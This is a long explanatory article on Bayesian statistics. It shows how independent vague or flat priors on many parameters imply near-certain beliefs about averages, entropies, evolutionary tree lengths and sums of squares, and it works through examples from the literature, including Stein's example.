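# Vague priors on many parameters and the strong beliefs they jointly imply

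## What a prior says about quantities it never mentions

In Bayesian statistics, probabilities measure how strongly someone believes each possible value of an unknown quantity. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the unknowns, called the prior, and uses data to update it to a new distribution, called the posterior. Realistic models often contain dozens or thousands of unknowns, and analysts rarely have a considered opinion about each one, so they usually give each unknown its own weak prior. Although each prior is weak on its own, together they can imply near-certainty about totals, averages and predictions that the analyst never thought about.

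Suppose an analyst knows nothing about bicycle ownership in ten towns, and so treats the share of households that own a bicycle as equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, independently in each town. Any single share then has a 20% chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.6, but the average of the ten has a 72% chance. A single share has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 0.9, while the average has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance. (For the average to exceed 0.9, the ten shortfalls from 1 must add up to less than 1, and that corner of a ten-dimensional cube has volume 1/10!.) High shares in some towns nearly always offset low shares in others, so an analyst who meant to express ignorance has nearly ruled out the possibility that almost all households across the ten towns own a bicycle.

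### Bayes' theorem and the kinds of prior

Write θ for the unknowns, or parameters, and y for the data. Reid, in *Distributions for Parameters*, gives the rule that connects them:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

Here p(θ) is the prior, p(θ | y) is the posterior, and p(y | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model if the unknowns equal θ. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior gives a credible interval, a range that contains the unknown with a stated probability. Reid's example is a 2020 household survey in Ohio of antibodies to the virus that causes Covid-19, which estimated prevalence at 1.3%, with a 95% credible interval from 0.2% to 2.7%. The data are fixed once observed, so the 95% is a degree of belief, and Reid points out that it essentially comes from the prior.

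A vague prior expresses little knowledge about one parameter by spreading probability widely over its values. A flat prior, like the one on each town's share, is a vague prior with constant density. On an unbounded range, a constant density has infinite total mass, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call the prior improper. Bayes' theorem often still produces a proper posterior from an improper prior, though Reid warns that in some models it does not.

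The parameters also need a joint prior, which covers how they depend on one another. The bicycle example assumed independence, the simplest choice, so learning one town's share changes nothing about the others, and the joint density is the product of ten separate ones. A different analyst might suppose that all ten towns have the same share, and that this share is uniform between 0 and 1. Both joint priors give each town's share the same uniform distribution. But under the common share the average is also uniform, and its chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.6 drops from 72% back to 20%. So the ten separate priors do not settle what the analyst believes about the average. The higher figure comes from assuming independence, which analysts often do without much thought. Reid describes many applied papers whose authors report "standard vague priors", assume that these are independent, and continue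 without attention to the properties of the resulting inference.

### Working out an implied prior

A derived quantity, written g(θ), is anything the analyst can compute from the parameters, such as an average, a distance, or a predicted probability of rain. The joint prior fixes a distribution for g(θ), called the implied prior here and the induced or push-forward prior by other writers. The probability that g(θ) falls in some range is the total prior probability of the θ values that put it there. The analyst does not choose implied priors separately and cannot avoid them, because the joint prior fixes one for every derived quantity.

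With a single parameter, a change of variables gives the implied prior. Suppose a square has an unknown side s, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1 metre, and area a = s². The side has probability 1/2 of being under half a metre, so the area has probability 1/2 of being under 0.25 square metres. A flat prior on area would make that probability only 1/4. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, gives the rule for densities as p(a)|da| = p(s)|ds|. Since s = √a, the flat prior on the side favours small areas, with an implied density of 1/(2√a) that is very high near zero and falls to 1/2 at the largest area.

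With many parameters the algebra soon becomes unmanageable, and simulation takes over. The analyst draws a full set of parameters from the joint prior, computes g, stores the result, repeats this some thousands of times and plots the results. For the ten towns, 10,000 repetitions give roughly 7,200 averages between 0.4 and 0.6, about three above 0.8 and almost certainly none above 0.9. (If the analyst goes on to draw data from the model as well, this becomes prior predictive simulation, a general way of checking models.)

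### Choice of scale and number of parameters

The square and the ten towns show two different troubles, and it is easy to run them together.

A prior that is flat in a square's side length is not flat in its area, and nothing about squares makes either one the right scale for expressing ignorance. Cousins points out that any continuous variable can be transformed into its own cumulative probability, which is uniform. Every continuous prior is therefore flat on some scale, and choosing a prior amounts to choosing that scale.

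The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that uses the measurement model to choose the scale on which the prior is flat. Two analysts who write the same model with different parameters, such as length and area, therefore end up with the same beliefs. But the prior then depends on the instrument. If a detector's errors are Gaussian in a particle's mass m, Jeffreys's prior is flat in m. If they are Gaussian in m², the prior is flat in m², so its density in m is proportional to m. According to Cousins, Jeffreys's prior is still the most common default among statisticians for one-parameter models.

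Choosing a better scale for each parameter weakens the strong belief about the ten towns' average but does not remove it. Jeffreys's prior for a share p has density proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is highest near 0 and 1, so a single share has only a 13% probability of lying between 0.4 and 0.6. If all ten towns have that prior, independently, their average still has about a 62% chance of lying in that range. The strong belief comes from combining many independent priors, and it grows with their number. Under flat priors, the chance is 20% for one town, 36% for the average of two and 72% for the average of ten. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of a smooth function of many independent quantities to be almost constant.

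Anyone who reviews the priors one by one will also miss the strong beliefs they jointly imply. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) insist in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that the analyst has to examine the joint behaviour of the parameters because it affects the inferences.

### Early warnings

In *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Physicists*, a 2003 keynote address to physicists and statisticians, Efron called "the facile use of what appear to be uninformative priors" dangerous in high dimensions. He had in mind a result from the early 1960s about estimating several unknown means, each from a single normal measurement with variance 1. Under a flat prior on all the means, the estimate of each mean is its own measurement. Charles Stein and Willard James showed that, with three or more means, an estimator that pulls all the measurements towards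 a common point has a smaller expected total squared error than these seemingly sound estimates, whatever the true means are.

Efron used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The raw averages had 3.5 times the squared error of averages shrunk toward the group mean. Independent flat priors on ten or twenty players leave out the fact that players resemble one another, even though a flat prior on any one player looks harmless. Efron noted that a prior that treats the means as draws from a common normal distribution of unknown spread does better than the flat prior, and he described it as the more uninformative of the two.

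Cousins quotes the statistician David Cox as calling the notion of a flat prior in a many-dimensional problem "untenable". Battey and Cox (2022), in *Some Perspectives on Inference in High Dimensions*, still list flat priors, alongside maximum likelihood, among the standard approaches that often run into difficulty when there are many unknown parameters. Gelman and Yao (2020), though proponents of Bayesian data analysis, also include in their list of its holes that flat or weak priors lead to terrible inferences about things people care about.

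*Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors* (Seaman, Seaman and Stamey, 2012) describes the problem more generally. Analysts often place diffuse priors on parameters when they want to learn about a function of those parameters. Those priors may imply a highly informative prior on the function, which influences its posterior in unintended ways. Users of "noninformative" priors do not always recognise this.

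One example is an evenness index for K proportions that add up to 1. The index is −Σθᵢ log θᵢ / log K, which equals 1 when all the proportions are equal and 0 when one category has everything. A uniform prior over all possible sets of proportions favors high evenness, even though it looks neutral. For eight categories, the expected evenness under this prior is 0.83, and most of the probability lies above 0.5.

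### When a strong implied prior does harm

Every joint prior implies strong beliefs about something, so finding such a belief does not mean the prior is mistaken. The belief does harm only if it is wrong, it matters to the question being studied, and the data do not correct it.

The implied belief that the average is near one half may be reasonable for ten unrelated shares, such as bicycle owners in one town and left-handed people in another. It is a poor bet for bicycle ownership in ten towns of one country, because the towns have so much in common. Even then, someone who has surveyed a single town and only wants to know about that town can ignore the implied prior on the average, because under independence the other nine towns do not affect the estimate.

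Data correct an implied belief slowly when they are divided among many parameters. Suppose a survey asks two households in each of the ten towns, and all twenty own a bicycle. Under independent flat priors, each town's posterior mean is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75, so the average across towns also has a posterior mean of 0.75, with a 95% credible interval from about 0.62 to 0.86. The joint prior with a common share gives a posterior mean of 21/22, or about 0.95, with an interval from 0.84 to just under 1. Twenty answers would be plenty for estimating one share, but the independent priors leave ten to estimate, with only two answers for each. With 200 households in each town, all of them owners, the independent priors give 0.995, and the two results nearly agree.

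In *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, Kamary and Robert (2014) think that the data usually correct the prior and that Seaman and colleagues raised too much alarm. They reexamined all four of the 2012 paper's examples. For the evenness index, they simulated data and compared four priors of very different shapes. The posterior means ranged from 0.31 to 0.45 with 50 observations, but were all between 0.395 and 0.397 with 10,000, where the uniform prior's initial expectation of 0.83 had no visible effect. This is reassuring for a problem with eight categories and at least 50 observations.

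Kamary and Robert's logistic regression is less reassuring, because the estimated slope depends heavily on the prior. The model has an intercept and a slope, and it uses the length of a Swiss banknote to predict whether the note is genuine. With a sample of 200 notes, a flat prior, Jeffreys's prior and a third default that adapts to the scale of the data all give a slope of about −1.1. Independent normal priors on both parameters give −0.016 with a standard deviation of 10, −0.088 with 25, and −0.64 with 100. Yet the intercept divided by the slope has an absolute value of about 215 under every prior, and this is the length at which the model gives even odds that a note is genuine. So the data determine the length at which the prediction switches from genuine to counterfeit, but the prior can still largely determine how sharp the switch is. Kamary and Robert fairly blame the arbitrary choice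 of standard deviation. But Seaman and colleagues had used 25 to express a lack of information about a different logistic regression, and the problem can't be seen from the number alone.

Sample size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a flat prior is safe, even with one parameter. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey of about 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior on the difference gives a 99.2% posterior probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable, and known differences between groups reach only about half a point. Under a prior that puts the difference at around a tenth of a point in either direction, the best estimate falls to 0.007 of a point. The flat prior was badly wrong about the one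 quantity of interest, and a sample of 3,000 was too small to correct it. Gelman and colleagues say the same flat prior and sample size would have worked well if the real difference had been 5 points or more.

They also describe models in which the prior continues to matter however much data is collected. When the number of parameters grows with the sample size, the posterior can concentrate on a whole surface of parameter values that fit equally well, and the prior still determines how probability is spread along that surface.

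## Why averages and totals become nearly certain

Across the ten towns, high shares offset low ones, so the average stayed close to one half. How close it stays depends on how many quantities are averaged and whether they tend to rise and fall together.

### Independent and correlated quantities

If p unknown quantities are independent and each has a prior standard deviation of σ, their variances add, so the total has variance pσ². Dividing the total by p divides its variance by p², so the average has variance σ²/p and standard deviation σ/√p. For example, a share with a uniform prior between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, and the average of ten such shares has a standard deviation of 0.09. With p = 1000 and σ = 1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.03.

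The mean of the total grows in proportion to p, but its standard deviation grows only as σ√p. If each of 1,000 independent quantities has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the total has mean 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. An analyst with this prior would not be surprised to see any one quantity at half its mean, but a total of 500 would be almost 16 standard deviations below the mean.

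Now suppose that every pair of quantities has the same correlation ρ, and so a covariance of ρσ². The total then picks up p(p − 1) covariance terms as well as the p variances:

Var(average) = [pσ² + p(p − 1)ρσ²] / p² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/p + ρ]

Only the first term in the brackets shrinks as p grows. With p = 1000, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.32, ten times what it would be if the quantities were independent. The average of these 1,000 quantities is about as uncertain as the average of ten independent ones, and adding another 100,000 would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

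Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance of the average of 1,000 quantities. Nobody could form an opinion on whether two unknowns have a correlation of 0.001 or of zero, and for two unknowns it makes no difference. Independence is a far stronger assumption about a thousand quantities than about a pair. (The same arithmetic applies to the number of failures in a large system whose parts share a cause.)

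The derivation also needs σ to be finite. Some analysts use the Cauchy distribution as a vague prior because of its heavy tails, but it has no finite variance. The average of a thousand independent Cauchy quantities has exactly the same distribution as one of them, because a few enormous values dominate the average.

### Functions other than averages

Averages are the easiest case, but other functions of many quantities can also become nearly certain. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of any function g of p independent quantities. Redrawing one quantity from its prior while leaving the rest alone changes g by some amount. The variance of g is at most half the sum, over all p quantities, of the expected square of this change. For an average, each expected squared change is 2σ²/p², so the bound is σ²/p, which is the exact variance. For other functions, the variance may be lower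 than the bound, and the bound is small whenever no single quantity has much influence on g.

McDiarmid's inequality gives a limit on probabilities. If changing the i-th quantity alone can never move g by more than cᵢ, then

P(|g − E[g]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²)

For the average of 1,000 shares between 0 and 1, each cᵢ is 1/1000. The probability that the average differs from its expected value by 0.1 or more is at most 2e⁻²⁰, about four in a billion. This bound holds for any independent priors on the shares, including Jeffreys priors.

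These are instances of concentration of measure, an idea that Vitali Milman popularised in the 1970s, according to *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024). Talagrand (1994) described it geometrically in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*. If the quantities are independent and a set A has probability of at least one half, then most of the probability lies close to A. Talagrand defines "close" in several ways, the simplest being the number of quantities one would have to change to land inside A. With 1,000 quantities, more than 99.99% of the probability lies fewer than 100 changes away.

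To see why this makes g nearly constant, let g be the average of the 1,000 shares and let A contain every combination whose average is at or below the median. Changing fewer than 100 shares moves the average by less than 0.1, so the probability that the average exceeds its median by 0.1 or more is less than 0.01%. The same argument in reverse gives the same limit for falling 0.1 or more below the median. The only property of averages it uses is that changing a few of the quantities cannot move them far. Suitably scaled sums of squares concentrate for much the same reason.

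### The entropy of a thousand categories

The evenness index that Seaman and colleagues used for eight categories is the entropy of the proportions divided by its maximum. For probabilities q₁, …, q_K, the entropy in bits is S = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, and its maximum is log₂ K.

Researchers often want to estimate the entropy of a distribution from few samples. *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* (Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, 2002) mentions three- and four-word phrases in English, short stretches of DNA, and the "words" that neuroscientists make by cutting a neuron's response into time bins. In each case the possible categories can far outnumber the observations.

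A Dirichlet prior over sets of K probabilities has a density proportional to the product of the terms qᵢ^(β−1), so it is uniform when β = 1. An analyst can sample from the uniform prior by drawing K independent numbers from an exponential distribution and dividing each by their total. The entropy is therefore a function of K independent quantities, and when K is large none of them has much influence.

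Nemenman and colleagues use exact formulas for the mean and variance of the entropy, which they corrected from earlier work by Wolpert and Wolf:

E[S] = [ψ(Kβ + 1) − ψ(β + 1)] / ln 2

Var[S] = [(β + 1)/(Kβ + 1) · ψ₁(β + 1) − ψ₁(Kβ + 1)] / (ln 2)²

Here ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and ψ₁, the trigamma function, is the derivative of ψ. When β = 1, the mean reduces to (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) / ln 2. For K = 1000, where the maximum possible entropy is 9.97 bits, the formulas give the following values.

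| β | Common name | Expected entropy (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform, or Laplace's rule | 9.36 | 0.025 |
| 1/2 | Jeffreys's prior | 8.91 | 0.041 |
| 0.02 | – | 5.14 | 0.25 |
| 1/1000 | Schürmann–Grassberger | 1.44 | 0.61 |

An analyst who calls all distributions over 1,000 categories equally likely has fixed the entropy at 9.36 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.025, before seeing any data. If the categories are words and each word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true in real texts, the entropy is 7.49 bits, about 76 standard deviations below the mean of the uniform prior. Jeffreys's prior does not help, because it moves the expected entropy by less than half a bit and leaves the distribution of entropy almost as narrow. Nemenman and colleagues show that no fixed β gives a standard deviation much above 0.61 bits, so every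 prior in the family is narrow compared with the possible range of almost ten bits.

Data correct this belief slowly. Under the uniform prior, the estimated probability of a category that has turned up nᵢ times in N observations is (nᵢ + 1)/(N + K). The prior therefore has the same effect as K extra observations, one in every category. If the first 100 observations all fall in the same category, the posterior mean of the entropy is still 8.94 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, although most people would conclude from those observations that the distribution is very uneven. Even after 1,000 identical observations, the mean is 5.67 bits.

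Nemenman and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. They generated a distribution typical of β = 0.02 and then estimated its entropy with β set to 0.001, 0.02 and 1. The two wrong settings gave wrong answers with very small error bars. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013) explain in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* that the narrow credible intervals reflect narrow prior uncertainty rather than strong evidence from the data. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) proves that, in the worst case, Dirichlet priors with a fixed β do not improve on simply computing the entropy of the observed frequencies when the number of categories is large. That simpler method is well known to underestimate entropy.

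### A prior that is flat in entropy

Nemenman and colleagues use this narrowness in their remedy. Each value of β concentrates the entropy in a narrow range, and raising β from zero moves that range from 0 up to log₂ K. They therefore treat β as unknown and mix the Dirichlet priors for different values of β. They weight each β by the derivative dξ/dβ, where ξ(β) is the expected entropy at that β, so that the narrow ranges are evenly spread. The resulting mixture is nearly flat in entropy, although each component is sharply peaked.

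The analyst estimates entropy by computing the posterior mean at each β and averaging the results, giving more weight to values of β that make the observed counts more probable. In simulations with 1,000 categories and three very different distributions, this estimate's relative error fell to about 10% after 30 observations. Estimates with a fixed β, and the usual corrections to the observed frequencies, had errors too large to fit on the same chart until the sample exceeded 100.

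Thirty observations provide very little information about each of 1,000 probabilities, but repeats among them are informative about the entropy. If 32 categories were equally common and the rest never occurred (an entropy of 5 bits), about 14 of the 435 pairs of observations would match. If 656 categories were equally common instead (9.36 bits), there would usually be one match or none. The uniform prior makes little use of this information because it already puts nearly all its probability close to one entropy value.

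Nemenman and colleagues acknowledge three limits of the method. The counts may provide little evidence for any particular β, which leaves a very wide posterior. They may also point to β near zero, where the spikes are wider and lopsided and the mixture puts extra weight on an entropy of zero. Finally, a prior that is flat in entropy may still estimate the individual probabilities poorly.

The method also requires the analyst to know how many categories there are. Nemenman addressed the case where this number is unknown in *Inference of entropies of discrete random variables with unknown cardinalities*. Archer and colleagues allowed infinitely many categories by replacing the Dirichlet priors with Pitman–Yor processes, which can represent a long tail of rare categories, such as the rare words of a language. These refinements still mix over a family of narrow priors so that the quantity of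 interest has a wide prior.

### The length of evolutionary trees

Biologists ran into the same problem with totals. When they reconstruct an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences, they estimate each branch's length as the expected number of substitutions (changes of one DNA letter to another) per site. An unrooted tree of 100 species has 197 branches. A common default was an independent exponential prior with mean 0.1 on each length.

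An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the total length of the 197 branches has mean 19.7 and standard deviation 0.1 × √197, or about 1.4. Each branch's prior density is highest at zero, so anyone who checks the branches one at a time will see a preference for short ones. Yet the prior probability that the whole tree is shorter than 1 is about 10⁻¹⁷⁵. Lewis (2026) makes the same point in a phylogenetics lecture, under the heading "Beware of induced priors", using a tree of 100 branches whose total length has mean 10.

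A simplified model shows how this distorts the results. Suppose a biologist could count the substitutions on every branch directly, in sequences 1,000 sites long. The species are so closely related that the whole tree has only 100 substitutions, so the natural estimate of the tree length is 100/1000 = 0.1. Under the exponential priors, a branch with s substitutions has a posterior mean length of (s + 1)/1010, as if each branch had one extra substitution. The tree has 197 branches, so the extra substitutions outnumber the real ones, and the posterior mean of the tree length is 297/1010, or 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This estimate is nearly three times too long, and its credible interval lies far above 0.1.

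Real analyses are harder because nobody observes the substitutions. On a very long branch, so many changes occur that the sequences at its two ends look unrelated, and lengthening the branch further makes no difference to the data. Rannala, Zhu and Yang pointed out in 2012 that the likelihood therefore levels off for very long branches instead of falling to zero, so the posterior there depends mainly on the prior. They attributed most of the implausibly long trees that Bayesian programs had produced to the default prior. Brown, Hedtke, Lemmon and Lemmon had examined six such data sets in 2010. Both groups also considered another explanation, that the simulation used to compute the posterior can get stuck among very long trees.

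With the replacement, which Rannala, Zhu and Yang called a compound Dirichlet prior, the analyst puts a wide prior on the total tree length and then uses a Dirichlet distribution to divide that length among the branches. Under the old exponential priors, the branches' shares of the total already had a uniform Dirichlet distribution and were independent of the total. In its simplest form, the new prior keeps that distribution of shares and replaces only the narrow distribution of the total.

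In the simplified model, an exponential prior with mean 1 on the tree length gives a posterior mean of 101/1001, or about 0.10. The prior now adds one substitution to the whole tree instead of 197. It also gives any two branches a correlation of about one third, because branches are longer on average when the tree is longer. This correlation keeps the total uncertain, as the common-correlation formula requires.

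Zhang, Rannala and Yang (2012), in *Robustness of compound Dirichlet priors for Bayesian inference of branch lengths*, built the new priors into the program MrBayes and reanalysed Brown's six data sets. The default exponential priors produced extremely long trees, while the compound Dirichlet priors gave lengths much closer to the maximum likelihood estimates, the values under which the observed sequences are most probable. The results changed little when the prior mean of the tree length was varied by several orders of magnitude. Maximum likelihood estimates can be wrong, but results this stable cannot depend much on the prior on the total length.

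The compound Dirichlet prior only partly fixes the problem. According to *EmpPrior*, its default settings did not recover the maximum likelihood estimate for every data set. The paper proposes setting the prior from earlier studies that used the same genes in other groups of species. The uniform Dirichlet distribution that divides the total among the branches also has the entropy problem. With 197 branches, it puts the entropy of the shares at 7.02 bits, give or take 0.05, so the prior still implies a strong belief about how evenly the length is spread over the tree.

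### Comparisons between large subsets

Loosening the prior on the average hardly affects comparisons between parts of the list. Ritov (2025) bases a general objection on this in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*. He considers a statistician with thousands of parameters that are, as far as anyone knows, similar and unrelated. The natural prior treats them as independent or at least exchangeable, so any reordering of the list is equally probable.

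If the list is split into two large groups without looking at the values, an exchangeable prior treats the first group like a random selection from the whole list, so the two groups should have nearly equal means. If each parameter has standard deviation σ, every pair has correlation ρ, and the groups have a and b members, the difference between their means has variance σ²(1 − ρ)(1/a + 1/b). For two groups of 500, with σ = 1, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.063 under independence and 0.060 with ρ = 0.1. Raising ρ to 0.9 makes the overall average almost as uncertain as a single parameter, but it reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.02, because the parameters then share more of their variation and the shared part cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

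The prior therefore nearly rules out a list whose first and second halves have clearly different means. The same is true of any other large split chosen in advance, even though nobody who chose the prior had an opinion about each of those splits. Ritov asks whether statisticians are really committed to these implications.

His example uses hospital records with the hospitals' names removed. Each hospital supplies data on one or two patients. A patient's outcome depends on a treatment variable, whose effect is the same at every hospital, and on unknown features of the hospital. When a hospital has two patients, subtracting one record from the other removes the effect of the hospital's features, and these differences alone give an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect. The hospitals with one patient can make that estimate more precise only if they resemble the hospitals with two.

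Whether a hospital supplies a second patient depends on the size of the local population. The analyst has no reason to connect population size with the quality of care, so an analyst with an honest prior treats one-patient and two-patient hospitals as alike and uses all the data. If size and quality are slightly correlated, the estimate is biased. The analyst could instead give the two groups separate distributions, which would make the patients from one-patient hospitals uninformative about the effect. Ritov accepts that this works but denies that it describes what the analyst believes. That seems too strict here, because someone who stopped to think might well suspect that hospitals in big cities are different. But the analyst would have to think of this split among a great many possible ones.

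Ritov proves a version of a theorem that supports Bayesians. If some estimator gets close to the truth for every possible value of the parameters, then the posterior under any prior does too, except for parameter values that together have almost no probability under that prior. With a few parameters, these exceptions rarely matter. With very many, they can include nearly all the values that are typical under a similar prior. Ritov compares independent normal priors with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 against the same priors with mean 0.002. Nobody has beliefs precise enough to choose between them. For the 250,000 pixels of a small image, the expected averages are only one standard deviation of the average apart. For 25 million parameters, they are ten standard deviations apart, and the two priors put the average in almost entirely separate ranges.

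### Small errors that fail to cancel

Ritov's example of a weighted sum shows how an implied belief can spoil an estimate even when the prior on each parameter is reasonable. An analyst wants to estimate the sum Σ i^(−ξ) μᵢ, where μ₁, μ₂, … is a long list of unknowns, each measured once with independent noise of variance 1/n. The analyst knows that μᵢ lies between −i^(−ν) and i^(−ν), so the later unknowns must be small. Ritov takes ξ < 1/2 and ν + ξ > 1. The analyst has no idea how the μᵢ are related, and gives them independent priors symmetric about zero.

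When n = 10,000, ν = 1 and ξ = 1/4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and μᵢ can be no larger than 1/i in size. After about the hundredth unknown, this limit is smaller than the noise's standard deviation, so the Bayesian estimate of each μᵢ stays close to zero whatever the measurement was, which is sensible for any one μᵢ.

But the analyst wants the sum. Under uniform priors between the limits, the combined contribution of unknowns 101 to 10,000 to the weighted sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.015, because positive and negative values are equally likely and mostly cancel. If each μᵢ is actually half its upper limit, these unknowns contribute 0.43, almost 29 prior standard deviations from 0, and the Bayesian estimate misses nearly all of it. A frequentist who adds up the first 10,000 weighted measurements includes this contribution, but the total has noise with a standard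 deviation of 0.14. Both estimates miss another 0.2 from the unknowns after the first 10,000. The frequentist accepts more noise because independent noise partly cancels, while biases in the same direction add up.

The analyst could let all the μᵢ share an unknown tendency to be positive or negative and learn it from the data. That would correct the estimate when all the μᵢ have the same tendency, but not when only those after the first hundred have it, since an exchangeable prior nearly rules out such a difference between two large groups. Ritov describes a different prior that reproduces the frequentist's estimator, but leaves it to the reader to decide what world view it represents. It makes the sizes of the later μᵢ follow the weights in the sum, so an analyst who wanted a different weighted sum of the same unknowns would need a different prior.

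One could make the same complaint about the mixture prior for entropy and the compound Dirichlet prior for trees, since researchers designed both with one derived quantity in mind. The complaint is weaker there because a biologist usually has some idea of how long a tree could be before accepting the default prior, while nobody has a similar idea about every weighted sum of ten thousand small effects. A prior on the total length therefore describes the biologist's beliefs better than 197 independent exponential priors did.

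## Flat priors and the size of a long list of unknowns

A prior that is harmless for each unknown, and even for their average, can still imply a strong and wrong belief about their overall size. Positive and negative unknowns offset each other in an average, so the average can be near zero even when every unknown is large. A sum of squares measures their overall size because squares cannot offset each other. Researchers often want to know this size, for example the combined strength of many small effects or the distance between two objects with uncertain coordinates.

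### Volume far from the centre

A list of p unknowns gives the coordinates of one point in p-dimensional space. The point's distance from the origin, also called the length of the list, is the square root of the sum of the squared unknowns.

A ball of radius r in p dimensions has a volume proportional to rᵖ. Points within half the radius of the centre make up 1/2 of the ball in one dimension, 1/8 in three, and about one part in 10³⁰ in 100. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. Cousins warns physicists that uniform priors push the probability away from the origin to the boundary for this reason. Flat priors on p unknowns imply a density proportional to r^(p−1) for r, the length of the vector of unknowns. If the flat priors are improper, there is no boundary, and this density keeps increasing with r.

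Normal priors, unlike flat ones, do not favor ever larger lengths, but they confine the length to a narrow range. Suppose p regression coefficients have independent standard normal priors, and let r be the length of the coefficient vector. The joint density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), which is highest when all the coefficients are zero. But the volume available at distance r from that point grows as r^(p−1), and the product of density and volume is greatest at r = √(p−1). The squared length has mean p and standard deviation √(2p), so the length is close to √p, give or take about 0.7, however many coefficients there are. When p is large, almost all the probability therefore lies in a thin shell centered on the point of highest density but far from it. With 100 coefficients, the length has a 95% probability of lying between 8.6 and 11.4, and the probability that it is below 5 is about 10⁻¹⁵.

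Gelman and colleagues illustrate the effect on an analysis with an extreme example, a regression that has p coefficients with these same priors but only one observation. One observation can inform only one combination of the coefficients. The posterior is identical to the prior in every other direction, so it also concentrates near a sphere. (The paper gives the sphere's radius as 1, but it is about √p when the coefficients have unit variance.) If the output for 100 coefficients showed a length of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.7, all of that precision would come from the prior, but an analyst might think the data had measured the combined strength of the 100 effects. Gelman and colleagues call the prior "just a probability measure in the wrong place at the wrong time" unless the analyst has reason to expect coefficients of that overall size.

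### Stein's sum of squares

In 1959 Charles Stein published an example in which flat priors lead to a badly wrong estimate of the length, although the data contain good information about it. He was criticizing fiducial inference, R. A. Fisher's attempt to derive probability distributions for parameters without a prior. In this example the fiducial distribution equals the posterior under flat priors, so the criticism applies to both.

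An analyst measures n unknown means once each, with independent normal noise of variance 1, so that xᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, 1). The aim is to estimate T = Σμᵢ², and the natural place to start is W = Σxᵢ². Under a flat prior, the posterior for each μᵢ is normal with mean xᵢ and variance 1. The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

E[μᵢ² | x] = xᵢ² + 1, and therefore E[T | x] = W + n.

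Now hold the means fixed and imagine repeating the measurements. The same rule gives

E[xᵢ²] = μᵢ² + 1, and therefore E[W] = T + n.

So W − n is an unbiased estimate of T, meaning it equals T on average over repeated measurements. The posterior mean is larger than this estimate by 2n.

The posterior variance of T is 2n + 4W. If there are 100 means and all of them are zero, W is about 100, so the posterior for T has a mean of about 200 and a standard deviation of about 24. The true value of T is 0, more than eight standard deviations below the posterior mean. The same problem occurs if every mean is either 1 or −1. T is then 100, but the posterior mean is about 300 with a standard deviation of 32, and a 95% credible interval for T practically never contains the true value.

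Geometry explains the error. The noise in the 100 measurements is a list of length about √n, and in many dimensions it points almost at right angles to the list of true means. By Pythagoras's theorem, the noise makes the measured list longer than the true one, so W is about T + n and the analyst should subtract n from W to estimate T. Under flat priors, however, the posterior treats the true list as the measured list plus another random displacement, again nearly at right angles, which adds n a second time. In *Fiducial inference then and now*, Dawid (2020) notes that W − T has expectation n over repeated measurements but −n under the fiducial distribution, which he takes as a sign of serious inadequacy.

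Each of the 100 posteriors is reliable on its own. The interval xᵢ ± 1.96 contains μᵢ in 95% of repetitions whatever μᵢ is, so about 95 of the 100 intervals contain their true values. The posterior for the average of the means is also reliable. Its standard deviation is 0.1, which equals the sampling error of the average measurement. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) proves a general result that covers any weighted sum of the means. If such a sum is truly below some cutoff, the posterior probability that it is below the cutoff will be less than 5% in at most 5% of repetitions. This guarantee does not extend to a sum of squares, which is not a weighted sum of the means.

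The overestimate grows with the number of means. When the true means are all zero, it is less than one posterior standard deviation for a single mean and about 82 for 10,000 means. Taking more measurements reduces the overestimate only slowly. If there are n means, each about 1 in size and measured m times, it is roughly √(n/m) posterior standard deviations. Reducing it to one standard deviation therefore takes about n measurements of each mean, or 10,000 measurements in total for 100 means.

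Some statisticians have resisted Stein's conclusion. Dawid recounts that Wilkinson accepted the contradiction in 1977 and let the joint distribution coexist with a separate distribution for T based on W alone, which meant giving up the axioms of probability. Plante (1984), in *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example*, showed that when n is large, the same interval can belong both to a rule that almost never covers the truth and to a rule that almost always does, so we can't judge an interval's reliability from the interval alone. This does not help an analyst who routinely uses flat priors on long lists of unknowns, because the intervals produced that way almost never cover the true sum of squares.

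### A shared scale for the unknowns

One way to estimate T properly is to use only W. The distribution of W depends on the means only through T, so the analyst can keep the values of T that make the observed W unsurprising. With 100 means and W = 100, T ranges from 0 to about 28 if the analyst rejects values that give a W this small less than a 5% chance. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) also bases its intervals for the length on W, and describes a substantially better solution as hard to imagine.

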